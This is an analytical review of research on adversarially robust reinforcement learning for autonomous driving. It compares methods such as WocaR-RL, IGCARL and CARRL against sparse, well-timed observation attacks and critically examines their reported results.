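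WocaR-RL trains the policy to raise both its ordinary and worst-case values. It also applies a smoothness penalty, with extra weight on states where the choice of action most affects later reward. This weighting is an early step towards focused defence, although the driving agents here lose reward mostly by losing speed. On the two-legged walker, WocaR-RL earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the refined version of ATLA, with about half the training data and running time.

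Schott and colleagues point out that WocaR-RL trains only in undisturbed runs, so the agent may never visit the states an attack would lead it into. This weakness matters especially at critical moments. For example, a car that never stops by mistake in the oncoming lane during training gets no practice at leaving it.

Later researchers mostly varied the strength of the attack. Schott and colleagues describe A2P-SAC, a 2024 method that strengthens the attack when the agent does well and weakens it when the agent struggles. In ASA-PPO (2025), the attacker learns to divide its allowance between false observations and altered actions. Time-Discounted Robust Training (2024) instead varies the protection over the episode, with a smoothness penalty that is strictest at the start. Because the penalty depends on elapsed time, it is already weaker by the middle of a left turn, when the danger comes.

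### Perturbations that build up

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, extended worst-case estimation to attacks that grow over time. If pₜ is the perturbation at step t, their attacker must satisfy

‖pₜ − pₜ₋₁‖ ≤ mₜ, where mₜ = mₜ₋₁ + α · ‖pₜ₋₁‖

The limit m restricts how much the perturbation may change from one step to the next, and it rises as long as the attacker keeps interfering. With a starting limit of 0.01 and an α of 0.1, the largest perturbation is 0.01 at the first step, 0.021 at the second and 0.034 at the third, subject to an overall cap of ε. An attacker who waits two steps before interfering can use only 0.01 at the third. The rule therefore favours persistent interference and nearly rules out the sudden, isolated attacks that a sparse attacker relies on.

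The defence uses the same recursion as WocaR-RL, but with a safety cost in place of the reward and a maximum in place of the minimum. The policy must keep the resulting worst-case cost below a threshold. Two further constraints limit how strongly rewards at nearby steps may correlate and how quickly the spread of recent rewards may change. Xu and colleagues reason that their attacker learns from past rewards, so less predictable rewards are harder to exploit. Making rewards less predictable would do little against an attacker who already has the network's weights.

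They tested the method on two simulated robots, a ball and a car, each of which had to circle a hazard or run between two boundaries. Under the growing attack, the circling ball had an average safety cost of 75.4 when trained without any defence and 3.8 when trained with TCRL. Without the worst-case cost constraint, the TCRL ball's cost rose to 17.5.

### An attacker rewarded only for crashes

In the methods so far, the attacker's aim is partly or wholly to reduce the agent's reward, which fits driving poorly. DARRL, which He, Huang and Lv published in 2024, focuses more closely on the real danger, collisions. According to *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles*, the DARRL attacker searches at each step for the perturbation most likely to cause a collision, while the driver learns under safety constraints. The attacker optimises each step separately, so it cannot plan a perturbation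 that does nothing now but sets up a crash later.

The same 2025 paper introduced IGCARL (Intelligent General-sum Constrained Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) to remove this limitation. Its attacker is a soft actor-critic agent that receives 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. At each step it picks a target acceleration for the car, and the gradient method computes the perturbation in 50 rounds. Since the attacker learns from whole episodes, it can plan over several steps, for example by slightly delaying the car on the approach so that the car meets an oncoming vehicle in the junction. It has no attack budget. It could leave a step undisturbed by picking the acceleration the car was about to choose anyway, but it earns no reward for doing so.

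The driver maximises its usual reward for speed and safety, subject to two constraints:

- collision risk: average of Q_adv(o, π(o)) ≤ 0.01
- consistency: average of ( π(o) − π(o′) )² ≤ 0.01

Here o is the true observation, o′ is the false one, and Q_adv is the attacker's Q-value. The attacker is rewarded only for a crash, so Q_adv is roughly the discounted chance that the episode ends in a crash if the car takes a given action and the attack continues. The collision-risk constraint keeps this chance low for the actions the car takes on true observations. Without it, training on false observations could worsen the car's response to true ones. The consistency constraint keeps the car's action under attack close to the action it would take without the attack.

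A multiplier λ enforces each constraint. The training algorithm subtracts λ · (C − 0.01) from the driver's objective, where C is the current average, and after each update sets

λ ← max( 0, λ + α · (C − 0.01) )

While the policy violates the constraint, λ keeps rising and the violation becomes more expensive. Once the policy complies, λ falls again.

Both constraints apply to averages over all steps, so they can be satisfied even when an attack changes the action substantially at the few steps that matter. Suppose an attack leaves the action unchanged at 27 steps and shifts it by 0.3 at the other three. The average squared change is 3 × 0.09 / 30 = 0.009, which satisfies the consistency constraint. But on a scale from −1 to 1, a shift of 0.3 changes the car's acceleration by 2.3 m/s² at each of the three steps, and the car may be in the oncoming lane at those steps. Q_adv could support a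 more focused constraint because it is close to the failure probability F(s, a) in the definition of criticality. Comparing Q_adv across actions could show which steps are critical, but IGCARL doesn't use it this way.

The paper compares IGCARL with six other drivers on the left turn, over 200 test episodes per run. For five of the seven drivers, the table gives the share of episodes in which the car reached its lane without a collision.

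| Driver | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | Speed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100% | 41.3% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 13.05 m/s |
| Soft actor-critic | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% | 13.11 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 100% | 90.4% | 50.3% | 7.0% | 12.76 m/s |
| DARRL | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% | 12.78 m/s |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% | 12.57 m/s |

At an ε of 0.05, IGCARL succeeded in 87.2% of episodes and DARRL in 68.2%. The abstract describes this gap of 19 percentage points as an improvement of 27.9%, which is a relative figure. At an ε of 0.01, the undefended soft actor-critic driver did slightly better than either, so robust training brought no benefit against the weakest attack.

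IGCARL also did better at 0.05 than at 0.03, and so did DARRL. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* gives no explanation. For a single fixed driver, this cannot be a true worst-case result, because an attacker limited to 0.05 can use every perturbation available to one limited to 0.03. The researchers may have trained a separate driver for each ε, with harder training producing better drivers, or the attackers at 0.05 may not have learned as well. Fan, Lei and Chang's experiments showed how much results can depend on attacker training. Until the cause is known, 87.2% is best read as the success rate against one set of trained attackers, not as the driver's robustness at that perturbation size.

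A smaller test in the same paper supports Liang and colleagues' objection to smoothness penalties. The researchers shifted five observations from one episode both along and across the direction that most affects the action. Among the baselines, the TD3 driver changed its action the least, yet the learned attacker reduced its success rate to 5.3% at an ε of 0.05. Under random noise of size 0.05, the IGCARL driver's action never changed by more than 0.15, while DARRL's sometimes changed by more than 0.2. None of the paper's tests limited the number of attacked steps, so they do not show how IGCARL would handle an attacker who strikes only three times.

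### Do these methods make agents cautious everywhere?

The usual complaint about training under constant attack is that it produces uniform caution. This means slower or more conservative behaviour at every step, which the agent accepts as insurance against attacks that could come at any time. For the left turn, a precise version compares an ordinary policy π₀ with a robust one, π₁, in the same true state and without an attack:

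g(s) = π₀(s) − π₁(s)

A positive g(s) means the robust car accelerates less or brakes harder. Caution is uniform if g(s) is positive in nearly all states the car meets, including those where the criticality C(s) is close to zero. It is focused if g(s) is positive mainly where C(s) is high. In either case, the caution must also reduce failures under attack, because otherwise it only slows the car.

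Average speed cannot show whether IGCARL drove slightly slower throughout or much slower at a few moments. Without an attack, it averaged 12.57 m/s and PPO averaged 13.05, a difference of 0.48 m/s, or just under 4%. Over thirty steps, that difference could come from driving 0.48 m/s slower at every step or 4.8 m/s slower at three of them. The speeds are also weak evidence for caution of any kind, because the difference is small and FNI-RL, which never trained against an attacker, was almost as slow as IGCARL. DARRL was slightly faster than FNI-RL.

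Without an attack, the TCRL robots earned between 7% and 17% less reward than robots trained without a defence. Xu and colleagues say that the policy chooses safer actions even when they earn less reward. In three of the four tasks, the undefended robot broke the safety limits even when nobody attacked it, so part of the reward that TCRL gave up made the robot safer in ordinary conditions. The comparison is cleanest in the fourth task, where a car runs between two boundaries and both robots had a safety cost of zero without an attack. TCRL earned 760 and the undefended robot 814, so without an attack the lower reward brought no safety benefit. Under the growing attack, the undefended robot's safety cost rose to 30.8, against 0.18 for TCRL.

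The same attack raised the TCRL car's reward from 760 to 900, although it was designed to lower it. Xu and colleagues see this as a benefit of the defensive policy. More likely, the attack pushed the car into faster, riskier driving that the policy had been avoiding. In this task, an attack designed only to raise the safety cost also increased the reward of all four agents tested. This fits the idea that TCRL is cautious, but the figures are totals for whole episodes, so they do not show whether the car held back at every step or only near the boundaries.

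In driving, training under constant attack may instead make agents less cautious. Wei and colleagues argue that uniform training enforces "unnecessary caution throughout the trajectory", yet they describe the two drivers they tested that were trained this way as "overly aggressive". One of them, DARRL, collided in 18.3% of episodes in their undisturbed tests while driving at 12.73 m/s, about as fast as the ordinary soft actor-critic driver at 12.81 m/s. They attribute this to too few undisturbed training steps for DARRL to learn a stable representation of normal traffic. DARRL had collided in only 1.5% of undisturbed episodes in the IGCARL comparison, so the problem may depend on the training run. The slowest undisturbed driver in Wei and colleagues' comparison, at 10.98 m/s, was their own CARRL, which trains against sparse attacks.

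Training under constant attack may produce too much caution in one task and too little in another. If a car's observations are never reliable, driving slowly leaves it more time to recover from an error. But the car can also learn to give its observations less weight, which smoothness and consistency terms encourage. If the reward is mostly for speed, a car that gives little weight to other vehicles will tend to keep going. The driving results so far do not support the claim that constant attack always produces too much caution.

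### How new is defence against well-timed attacks?

In January 2026, Wei and colleagues called defences against well-timed attacks "largely unexplored" and presented CARRL as, to their knowledge, the first driving method to focus its defence on critical moments. Surveys mostly support the first claim. Schott and colleagues, whose survey now includes work from 2026, discuss the size of perturbations at length and name many methods for adjusting it, but give two paragraphs to the frequency of attacks. They warn that frequent attacks can make an agent overfit and neglect normal conditions, while rare ones may put too little pressure on it to learn. They suggest starting with few attacks and adding more as the agent improves. On timing, they cite only papers on attacks, including those by Lin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues, and say the same techniques could help in training.

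Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe two earlier studies that come closer. In one, on air traffic control, another group perturbed a safety-aware agent only at selected steps and found that this did about as much damage as frequent attacks. Wu and colleagues list the study under adversarial training, but they report only the effect of the attack, not how an agent performs after being retrained against it.

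The other, by Ren and colleagues, partly addresses the problem. Their system monitors a sliding window of traffic data for anomalies, marks periods when an attack seems likely, and limits how far the policy may deviate during them. To balance attacked and normal traffic states in training, it mixes them in a ratio that adapts as learning proceeds. The system already treats some periods as more dangerous than others, but it identifies them by signs of an attack, whereas a critical moment depends on how much harm a wrong action would do. An attacker who strikes once, with a small perturbation, may leave no anomaly to detect.

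There are other precedents outside driving. WocaR-RL gives important states extra weight, and Li and colleagues fine-tuned game-playing agents against an attacker that had learned when to strike. Methods such as policy smoothing, which can certify a finished policy, are a separate line of work. The precedents make Wei and colleagues' claim too broad if it covers every defence that treats some moments as more important than others. The claim is more defensible for their combination of features, a driver that trains against an attacker that has a fixed budget, is rewarded only for crashes and chooses when to strike.

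## Why rare attacks teach a policy little

A driver that trains against rare attacks may learn little from them. Several explanations for this exist, and they rest mainly on arithmetic and a short derivation. The experiments mostly concern the opposite mistake of training under too many attacks.

### Six samples in a batch of 64

If an attacker strikes on three of the thirty steps in every training episode, a tenth of the entries in the replay buffer contain a false observation, and a random batch of 64 holds about six of them. If the attacker appears in only one episode in a hundred, the share falls to one entry in a thousand. Only about one batch in 16 then includes an attacked sample, and the other updates use only clean data.

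Wei and colleagues say that uniform sampling dilutes the attacked samples and limits what the driver learns from them, but they did not train the same driver on uniformly drawn batches for comparison. When one step in ten is attacked, a uniform batch of 64 contains about six attacked samples on average, which does not show that six are too few. Each update follows the average gradient of the batch, so at first the attacked steps have roughly a tenth of the influence. As the driver masters normal traffic, its errors on clean steps shrink, and a few attacked samples with large errors can then largely determine the direction of the update. At this attack rate, dilution may therefore slow learning without preventing it.

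The one-in-a-thousand case also gives the driver few distinct attacks to learn from. A full buffer of a million entries holds about 33,000 episodes, of which about 330 contain an attack. The 1,000 attacked steps in these episodes must cover every combination of traffic, timing and false observation that the driver should learn to withstand. Some of those steps will be useless because the perturbation failed to change the action or no other vehicle was near. Sampling the 1,000 steps more often would correct the dilution but add no variety.

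### The curse of rarity

Even a batch that contains some attacked samples can give a poor estimate of how to improve the policy. Liu and Feng (2022) derive this in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* for safety-critical events in general, such as crashes and near misses. They do not discuss attackers, but the same argument applies to rare attacks.

A learning algorithm estimates the gradient by averaging over n samples. Let X be the gradient from one sample, for a single weight of the network, and let ρ (rho) be the share of samples that are critical. Liu and Feng assume that the normal samples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. Each one still pushes the weight a little up or down, and these pushes cancel only over many samples. The algorithm could average all n values of X, or it could first set X to zero for every normal sample and then average. Both estimates have the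 same mean, μ, but their variances differ:

variance with all samples = ( m − μ² ) / n

variance with normal samples set to zero = ( ρ · m − μ² ) / n

Here m is the average of X². The second line holds if X² is on average as large at critical steps as at normal ones. The first variance is then at least 1/ρ times the second. If one sample in a thousand is critical, the normal samples multiply the variance by at least a thousand.

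The signal also shrinks: if the critical samples have an average gradient of g, the overall average is only μ = ρ · g. For the signal to be twice its standard error, the algorithm needs about 4m / (ρ²g²) samples if it uses all of them, and about 4m / (ρg²) if it sets the normal ones to zero. The following numbers use invented values of g = 1 and m = 4.

| Share of critical samples | Samples needed, using all | Samples needed, normal ones set to zero |
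|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1,600 | 160 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 million | 16,000 |

Both entries in the last column contain 16 critical samples, which is enough if the other samples add no noise. When they do, making critical samples 100 times rarer multiplies the data needed by 10,000.

Liu and Feng prove the inequality under certain assumptions but do not test it on a trained driver. They argue that gradients may be equally noisy everywhere early in training, because the network starts from random weights. This becomes less plausible once the policy handles normal traffic well and the gradients there have shrunk. A crash may also produce a larger gradient than an ordinary step. In both cases, rarity would hinder learning less than the formula suggests. They also assume that normal steps contribute nothing, which is a simplification for a car rewarded for speed, since those steps teach it how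 fast to drive.

Liu and Feng add that an algorithm needs to learn from near misses as well as crashes, because crashes give it examples of what fails but none of what works. Much of an episode that ends in a crash may also be harmless driving from before the danger arose. So the attacked steps and the informative steps are not the same set. A false observation on an empty road teaches the driver little about safety. The steps just after an attack, when the car receives true observations again and has to recover, may teach it a lot.

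### The attacker's own shortage of data

The driver can learn only from attacks the training attacker has discovered, and the attacker also has little data. It earns a reward only for a collision, so thirty decisions produce at most one reward. As the driver improves, these rewards become rarer. If the driver crashes in one attacked episode out of 25, the attacker learns from the other 24 only that something did not work. An attacker that stops improving at this point leaves the driver unprepared for better-timed attacks. This is an inference, but it fits the wide differences Fan, Lei and Chang found between attackers trained from different random starts.

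The attacker is also hard to train because it can be rewarded for outputs that had no effect. At each step it outputs both the attack switch and a target acceleration, but the target is used only if it attacks. Wei and colleagues train the attacker with PPO. In its standard form, PPO adjusts the probability of both outputs together at every step, according to how well the episode went. Suppose the attacker waits at step 5, with full braking as its unused target, and then causes a crash at step 14 by making the car accelerate. PPO then makes full braking a more likely target in situations like step 5, although that target never reached the car.

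Wei and colleagues call these adjustments "spurious gradients" and avoid them by updating the target only at steps with an attack. They do not report how the attacker performs without this change. In theory, the unused targets should mostly add noise rather than a consistent error. An unused target does not affect whether the car crashes, so its adjustments cancel out over many episodes, apart from possible side effects of PPO's limits on each update. The unused targets are like the normal samples in Liu and Feng's case. With three attacks in thirty steps, nine tenths of the adjustments to the target are noise. Fan and colleagues ended each training episode when the attacks ran out, which removes the steps after the last attack but keeps all the earlier steps without attacks.

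### When attacks crowd out normal experience

The simplest way to get more attacked samples is to attack more often during training, but each extra attack replaces a true observation with a false one, and the agent also needs true observations to learn the task.

Behzadan and Munir (2017) varied the attack rate in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*. Their agents played the Atari games Breakout and Pong and learned Q-values from random batches of a replay buffer. Once an agent had nearly reached its best score, an attacker began perturbing each observation with a fixed probability while the agent kept learning. The attacker knew the network's current weights and used single-step gradient perturbations of at most 0.004.

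When the attacker perturbed 20% or 40% of the observations, scores fell and then recovered. At 80% and 100%, the agents did not recover before the experiment ended. When Behzadan and Munir then tested the agents without an attack, those trained at 20% and 40% played almost as well as the original agent, while those trained at 80% and 100% played much worse. Under a constant attack of the same size, agents that had trained under attack did better than agents that had not.

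Behzadan and Munir suggest that an agent starts to recover once its buffer contains a critical mass of attacked samples. They did not test this, for example by changing the buffer's size or how the algorithm samples from it. The explanation fits the delay before recovery at the two lower attack rates, but not the failure to recover at the higher ones, where attacked samples would have reached a critical mass sooner. Either a shortage of clean observations or the greater overall strength of the attack could explain that failure, since a higher rate changes both.

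The experiment shows that an agent can fail to recover when most of its observations are false, but it does not show that rare attacks teach an agent little. Even the lowest attack rate, one step in five, was twice the rate of three attacks in thirty steps, and the agents coped well with it. The attacks also came at random times. Well-timed attacks at the same rate would do more damage and occur in fewer kinds of situation.

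Behzadan and Munir also compared two ways of exploring. Some agents occasionally took a random action, while others had noise added to their network's weights. The agents with random actions lost less of their score before recovering, but those with noisy weights began to recover sooner. In the final test under constant attack, the agents with random actions did better. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovering more slowly had exposed these agents to a wider range of attacks, but leave testing this to later work.

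Wei and colleagues give a similar explanation for aggressive driving, but it is also untested because they did not vary the share of clean samples while keeping the attacker the same.

### A driver that forgot its normal driving

*Susceptibility of Autonomous Driving Agents to Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks* by Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023; not the survey writers Wu and Wang) gives more direct evidence of lost normal behaviour. In this driving study, the attacker waits for a dangerous moment and then adds an error to the car's steering (an action-space attack), leaving its observations unchanged. The car drives on a simulated motorway in CARLA at about 16 m/s and has to overtake six vehicles travelling at 6 m/s within 180 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Without an attack, the soft actor-critic driver passed an average of 5.96 of the six vehicles over 30 episodes and never collided.

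The attacker uses its own camera or a hidden motion sensor and tries to cause a side collision. A moment counts as critical if the car is within 60 degrees of being directly alongside another vehicle. During these moments, the attacker earns reward for pointing the car towards that vehicle. At all other times it loses reward for any steering error it adds, so it learns to wait. Successful attacks on this driver took 0.87 seconds on average, or about nine steps, and the fastest took 0.3 seconds. At full strength, the camera-based attacker cut the driver's reward by about 84%.

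Wu and colleagues first tried to defend the driver by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train the finished policy with the attacker present. They chose a random limit on the steering error for each episode, from zero to full strength, and controlled how often it was zero so that the driver still practised normal driving. The fine-tuned driver followed its planned path better under attack but worse under little or none. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because training on new cases changes the same weights that produced the old behaviour. Wu and colleagues found the ratio of attacked to normal episodes crucial, but they say that adjusting it only eases the problem without curing it.

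They then tried a progressive neural network. This keeps the original network's weights fixed and adds a second network, which trains on the attacks and can use what the first has learned. The new training changes only the second network, so it cannot overwrite normal driving. The car uses the original network in normal conditions and the new one under attack. This driver did better than the fine-tuned one under attack and kept its normal driving intact.

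The drawback is that something has to decide which column controls the car. In *Effects of Learning-Based Action-Space Attacks on Autonomous Driving Agents* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2023), a shorter paper on the same work, the switch depends on the strength of the attack, which a real car would have to detect. Detection would have to be very fast, because some attacks succeeded in three steps. If the detector misses an attack, the car keeps using the original, undefended policy when it most needs the defended one.

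A later paper from this group, *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025), says that both defences overfit or rely on knowledge of the attack. It replaces them with a conventional steering controller and a learned correction that switches on when the car's motion departs from a physical model. Under attack, this reduced the deviation from the planned path by up to 78%. Checking the car's motion in this way can detect when the car does not follow its steering commands, but it would probably miss a false observation, because the car would still correctly follow the policy's wrong commands.

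The progressive network's success suggests that the two kinds of experience interfere with each other when they train the same weights, and that separating them helps. However, this evidence comes from attacks on steering in one motorway task. If a single network has to handle both true and false observations, the defender still has to choose how much of each to include in training.

### Oversampling and what it costs

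Oversampling draws attacked samples from the buffer more often, which raises their share of each batch without adding attacks in the simulator. Wei and colleagues do this by keeping attacked and clean steps in separate buffers and drawing half of every batch from each buffer. The clean experience stays in storage, so the driver can keep training on normal traffic.

Filling half of each batch with attacked samples gives each one five times its natural weight if a tenth of all steps are attacked, and 500 times if one step in a thousand is. In the earlier example, with a fixed buffer of a million entries, training on 100,000 batches would use each of the 1,000 attacked samples about 3,200 times and each clean sample about three times. A network can reduce its errors on so few samples by memorising them, without learning anything that helps against a new attack. Many of the stored perturbations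 were also computed against an earlier version of the policy and may no longer change its action. With one attacked step in ten, the buffer would hold 100,000 attacked samples, each used about 32 times, so memorisation would be a much smaller risk.

The second drawback is that the driver learns as if half of all its observations were false. This matters mainly because the network may not always be able to distinguish false observations from true ones and learn a separate response to each. The perturbations are small, so a false observation may closely resemble a true one from another moment.

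Suppose the car is waiting to turn and observes a safe gap in the traffic. Going earns 1 point if the gap is real and loses 15 if an attack has faked it, while waiting earns nothing. Assume this observation is equally common among attacked and clean samples. If one sample in a thousand is attacked, going earns 0.999 − 0.015 = 0.98 points on average, so the car should go. In batches where half the samples are attacked, the average is 0.5 − 7.5 = −7 points, and the car learns to wait. Oversampling attacks has changed the best action, so the car may become too cautious even though attacks were rare.

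### Importance weights

The standard correction is to multiply each sample's contribution to the update by an importance weight:

weight = share in the buffer / share in the batch

With one attacked step in ten and half of each batch attacked, an attacked sample gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 and a clean one 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. With one in a thousand, the weights are 0.002 and 1.998. If g₁ is the average gradient at attacked steps and g₀ the average at clean steps, the weighted update in the first case is

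0.5 · 0.2 · g₁ + 0.5 · 1.8 · g₀ = 0.1 · g₁ + 0.9 · g₀

which is what uniform sampling would give on average. In the example of the gap, the car would again learn that going is worth 0.98 points when one sample in a thousand is false.

The correction also returns each attacked sample to its small original influence, so the signal is no larger than before. Any remaining benefit is a steadier estimate of g₁, which now rests on 32 samples per batch instead of six or fewer. The estimate of g₀ is less steady, with 32 samples instead of 58 or more. If the gradients are equally noisy at attacked and clean steps, as in Liu and Feng's derivation, the variance of the whole update rises by a factor of about 1.6 in the one-in-ten case and 2 in the one-in-a-thousand case. The update becomes steadier only if the spread of the gradients is larger at attacked steps than at clean ones, by a factor of more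 than three in the first case and about 32 in the second.

Importance weights work even less well when the defender raises the attack rate in the simulator itself. An extra attack changes everything that happens afterwards, so the correction has to multiply the weights of all the steps in the episode. Suppose an attacker that strikes at random raises its rate from 10% to 50% of the steps. A typical episode of 30 steps now contains 15 attacks and has a weight of 0.2¹⁵ · 1.8¹⁵, or about 0.0000002. An episode with three attacks has a weight of about 62,000 but occurs only about once in 260,000 episodes. A few episodes therefore dominate the result, and almost all the others have very little effect on it. Liu and Feng describe the same problem in safety testing, where the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. They say this is why most tests that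 rely on it cover only short scenes with few moving objects.

A compromise is to raise the weights to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). With a power of one half, an attacked sample in the one-in-a-thousand case counts about 22 times as much as it naturally would, instead of 500 times.

Full correction makes the driver learn as if attacks were as common as they are in the buffer, but the defender chose that rate, and nobody knows how often a real attacker will appear. A real attacker would show the car a false gap mainly when going is dangerous, so a gap seen at such a moment is less trustworthy than the overall attack rate suggests. A defender may therefore want to give attacks extra weight and accept somewhat worse performance without attacks. Wei and colleagues fill half of each batch with attacked samples, apply no importance weights, and report results for that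 ratio only.

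## Training that concentrates on critical moments

Wei and colleagues developed CARRL (criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning), which concentrates training on critical moments by combining rare, learned attacks with oversampling. Other researchers restart training from critical states, without an attacker, to give the agent more practice in them.

### CARRL's attacker

The attacker may interfere with at most five of the thirty steps in a left turn:

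b₁ + b₂ + … + b₃₀ ≤ 5

As before, bₜ is 1 if the attacker strikes at step t and 0 if it waits. Wei and colleagues limit the attacks because real disturbances are infrequent and constant ones would dominate what the driver learns.

CARRL's attacker receives the same inputs as Fan and colleagues' attacker, including the number of attacks left. That number matters because a doubtful opportunity may be worth trying with four attacks left but not with one. The attacker outputs the switch bₜ and a target acceleration uₜ for the gradient method.

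Because the game is general-sum, the attacker earns reward only for collisions. An attack costs it nothing, so only the budget keeps attacks rare.

Wei and colleagues train the attacker with PPO, which limits how far an update can change a policy. For each recorded action, PPO divides its probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. If the action turned out well, PPO stops reinforcing it once this ratio passes 1.2. The attacker's action has two parts, and standard PPO uses the product of their ratios:

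ρ = ρ_b · ρ_u

The unused targets discussed earlier can therefore also disturb the attacker's timing. If an update makes a successful wait 10% more likely and its unused target 15% more likely, the combined ratio is 1.1 · 1.15 = 1.265, and PPO stops reinforcing the decision to wait. CARRL instead uses

J = J_b + bₜ · J_u

where J_b and J_u are separate PPO objectives for the switch and the target, each with its own ratio. When the attacker waits, bₜ is 0 and the target drops out of the update. This mechanism comes from an earlier attack by Mo and colleagues (2022).

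### CARRL's driver

The driver learns with soft actor-critic from the two replay buffers described earlier. Each batch of N samples contains

number of attacked samples = ⌊ β · N ⌋

The separate buffers supply 32 samples of attacked steps when β = 0.5 and N = 64. Uniform sampling would supply about 11 if the attacker used all five attacks in a full-length episode, so the separate buffers roughly triple the weight of attacked steps.

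Only the switch bₜ determines which buffer a step goes into. The steps just after an attack, when the driver receives true observations again and has to recover, therefore count as clean. Under the same assumption about the attack rate, the driver trains on each of these steps 40% less often than it would with uniform sampling, although they may be among the most useful.

The value estimates also treat an attack as over once its step has passed. Leaving out soft actor-critic's bonus for varied actions, the driver learns the value of an action by moving its estimate towards

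rₜ + γ · Q(sₜ₊₁, π(sₜ₊₁))

where sₜ₊₁ is the true next observation, even if the attacker falsified what the driver received at that step. Taken literally, this is the reward the driver could expect if nobody attacked it again. WocaR-RL made the opposite assumption, that the attack never stops. With up to five attacks per episode, the correct estimate lies between the two. CARRL's estimate gives the driver no reason to slow down on the approach in case an attack comes in the junction.

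The last component limits how far an attack may change the driver's response. The policy assigns probabilities to different accelerations, and the constraint uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

average over attacked samples, of KL( π(· | s) ‖ π(· | s + δ) ) ≤ 0.1

If both distributions are bell curves of width σ with centres a distance d apart, the divergence is d² / (2σ²), and the limit allows a shift of about 0.45σ. That shift changes the car's acceleration by 0.7 m/s² when σ is 0.2 and by 1.7 m/s² when σ is 0.5. The driver can therefore also satisfy the constraint by making its actions more random.

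IGCARL has a similar constraint but averages it over all steps. CARRL leaves out the clean samples in a batch, which would all contribute zeros and so allow twice as much change at the attacked steps. Its constraint is still on an average, so a batch passes if 31 perturbations have no effect and one shifts the action by 2.5σ, which for a σ of 0.2 is 3.8 m/s². Old perturbations that no longer fool the current policy also lower the average, which allows the others to change the action more.

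A multiplier λ enforces the constraint, as in IGCARL, but it responds slowly. With Wei and colleagues' step size of 0.00005, λ would take 200,000 updates to rise by 1 if the average divergence stayed at 0.2, twice the limit.

The driver and the attacker train in alternation, so the attacker can look for new critical moments as the driver's policy changes.

### Results on the left turn

Wei and colleagues report training each driver five times from different random starts and testing it in 500 episodes per run. The table shows the average share of episodes that ended in a collision under the sparse attack and each driver's speed without an attack. SAC_Lag is soft actor-critic with an added safety constraint.

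| Driver | No attack | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.07 | Speed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0% | 82.17% | 87.33% | 90.00% | 12.97 m/s |
| Soft actor-critic | 10.83% | 56.67% | 87.00% | 90.83% | 12.81 m/s |
| TD3 | 12.67% | 57.67% | 82.50% | 89.50% | 12.76 m/s |
| SAC_Lag | 3.67% | 31.83% | 50.50% | 61.33% | 12.68 m/s |
| FNI-RL | 0% | 56.33% | 76.67% | 87.33% | 12.62 m/s |
| DARRL | 18.33% | 51.83% | 57.83% | 65.17% | 12.73 m/s |
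| CARRL | 0% | 3.67% | 4.40% | 38.67% | 10.98 m/s |

CARRL had far fewer collisions than any other driver at an ε of 0.03 or 0.05. SAC_Lag, which never trained against an attacker, came second at every perturbation size. DARRL, the only other driver with adversarial training, did worse than SAC_Lag both with and without an attack.

According to the abstract, CARRL reduces collisions by "at least 22.66%". That figure is in percentage points. At an ε of 0.07, the collision rate falls from 61.33% to 38.67%, a relative reduction of 37%. The introduction gives CARRL's collision rate of 3.67% alongside a reduction of 46.1%, but the rate is for an ε of 0.03 and the reduction is for an ε of 0.05.

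The results at an ε of 0.07 warrant some caution for two reasons. CARRL succeeded in 61.33% of episodes and collided in 38.67%, while SAC_Lag's rates were exactly the reverse. All four figures also have the same spread between runs, 0.29 points, although SAC_Lag's collision rate varied by 10.37 and 7.21 points at the smaller values of ε. This may be a coincidence, but it could also be a copying error, and the 22.66-point difference reported in the abstract depends on these figures.

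The other oddity is the number of test episodes. Five runs of 500 episodes make 2,500, so every average should be a multiple of 0.04%. CARRL's 4.40% is, but its 3.67% and most of the other collision rates under attack are not. These fit three runs of 200 episodes better. The difference between CARRL and the other drivers at 0.03 and 0.05 is too large for this to matter much, but three runs would be weak evidence for Wei and colleagues' claim that CARRL gives nearly the same result from every random start.

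CARRL's collision rate rises almost ninefold when ε increases from 0.05 to 0.07. A driver trained only on smaller perturbations might fail in this way, and a real attacker can exceed the limit the defender chose. Wei and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new attacker against each finished driver. If they didn't, the low collision rates may partly reflect an attacker poorly adapted to CARRL.

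The results hold up better when the traffic changes. In the main test, a new vehicle arrived with a probability of 0.5 per second. At 0.3, CARRL's success rate was 26.5 to 41.5 percentage points higher than the best other driver's. At 0.7, CARRL's success rate was close to 100% for an ε of 0.03 and above 50% for 0.07, while most of the other drivers almost always failed.

### The same driver under constant attack

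Wei and colleagues tested whether training against rare attacks works better than training against constant ones. They compared CARRL with high-frequency robust reinforcement learning (HFRRL), a variant that keeps CARRL's driver but removes the attacker's budget, so the attacker can perturb every step. CARRL had more successes and fewer collisions than HFRRL, both without an attack and under the sparse attack.

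Under constant attack, for which HFRRL had trained and CARRL had not, CARRL had 26.83% fewer collisions but also 6.5% fewer successes. An episode that ends in neither has run out of time. If both figures are percentage points, as elsewhere in the paper, the share of unfinished episodes must have been higher for CARRL by

26.83 + 6.5 = 33.33 points

In a third of all episodes, then, CARRL neither crashed nor succeeded, because it failed to complete the turn within thirty steps. Wei and colleagues conclude that focused defence "generalizes to global robustness". Stopping is better than crashing, but a car that gets stuck under attack has not learned to complete the turn despite it. The increase of exactly a third is also consistent with one of three training runs producing a driver that never finished, though only the results of the individual runs could confirm this.

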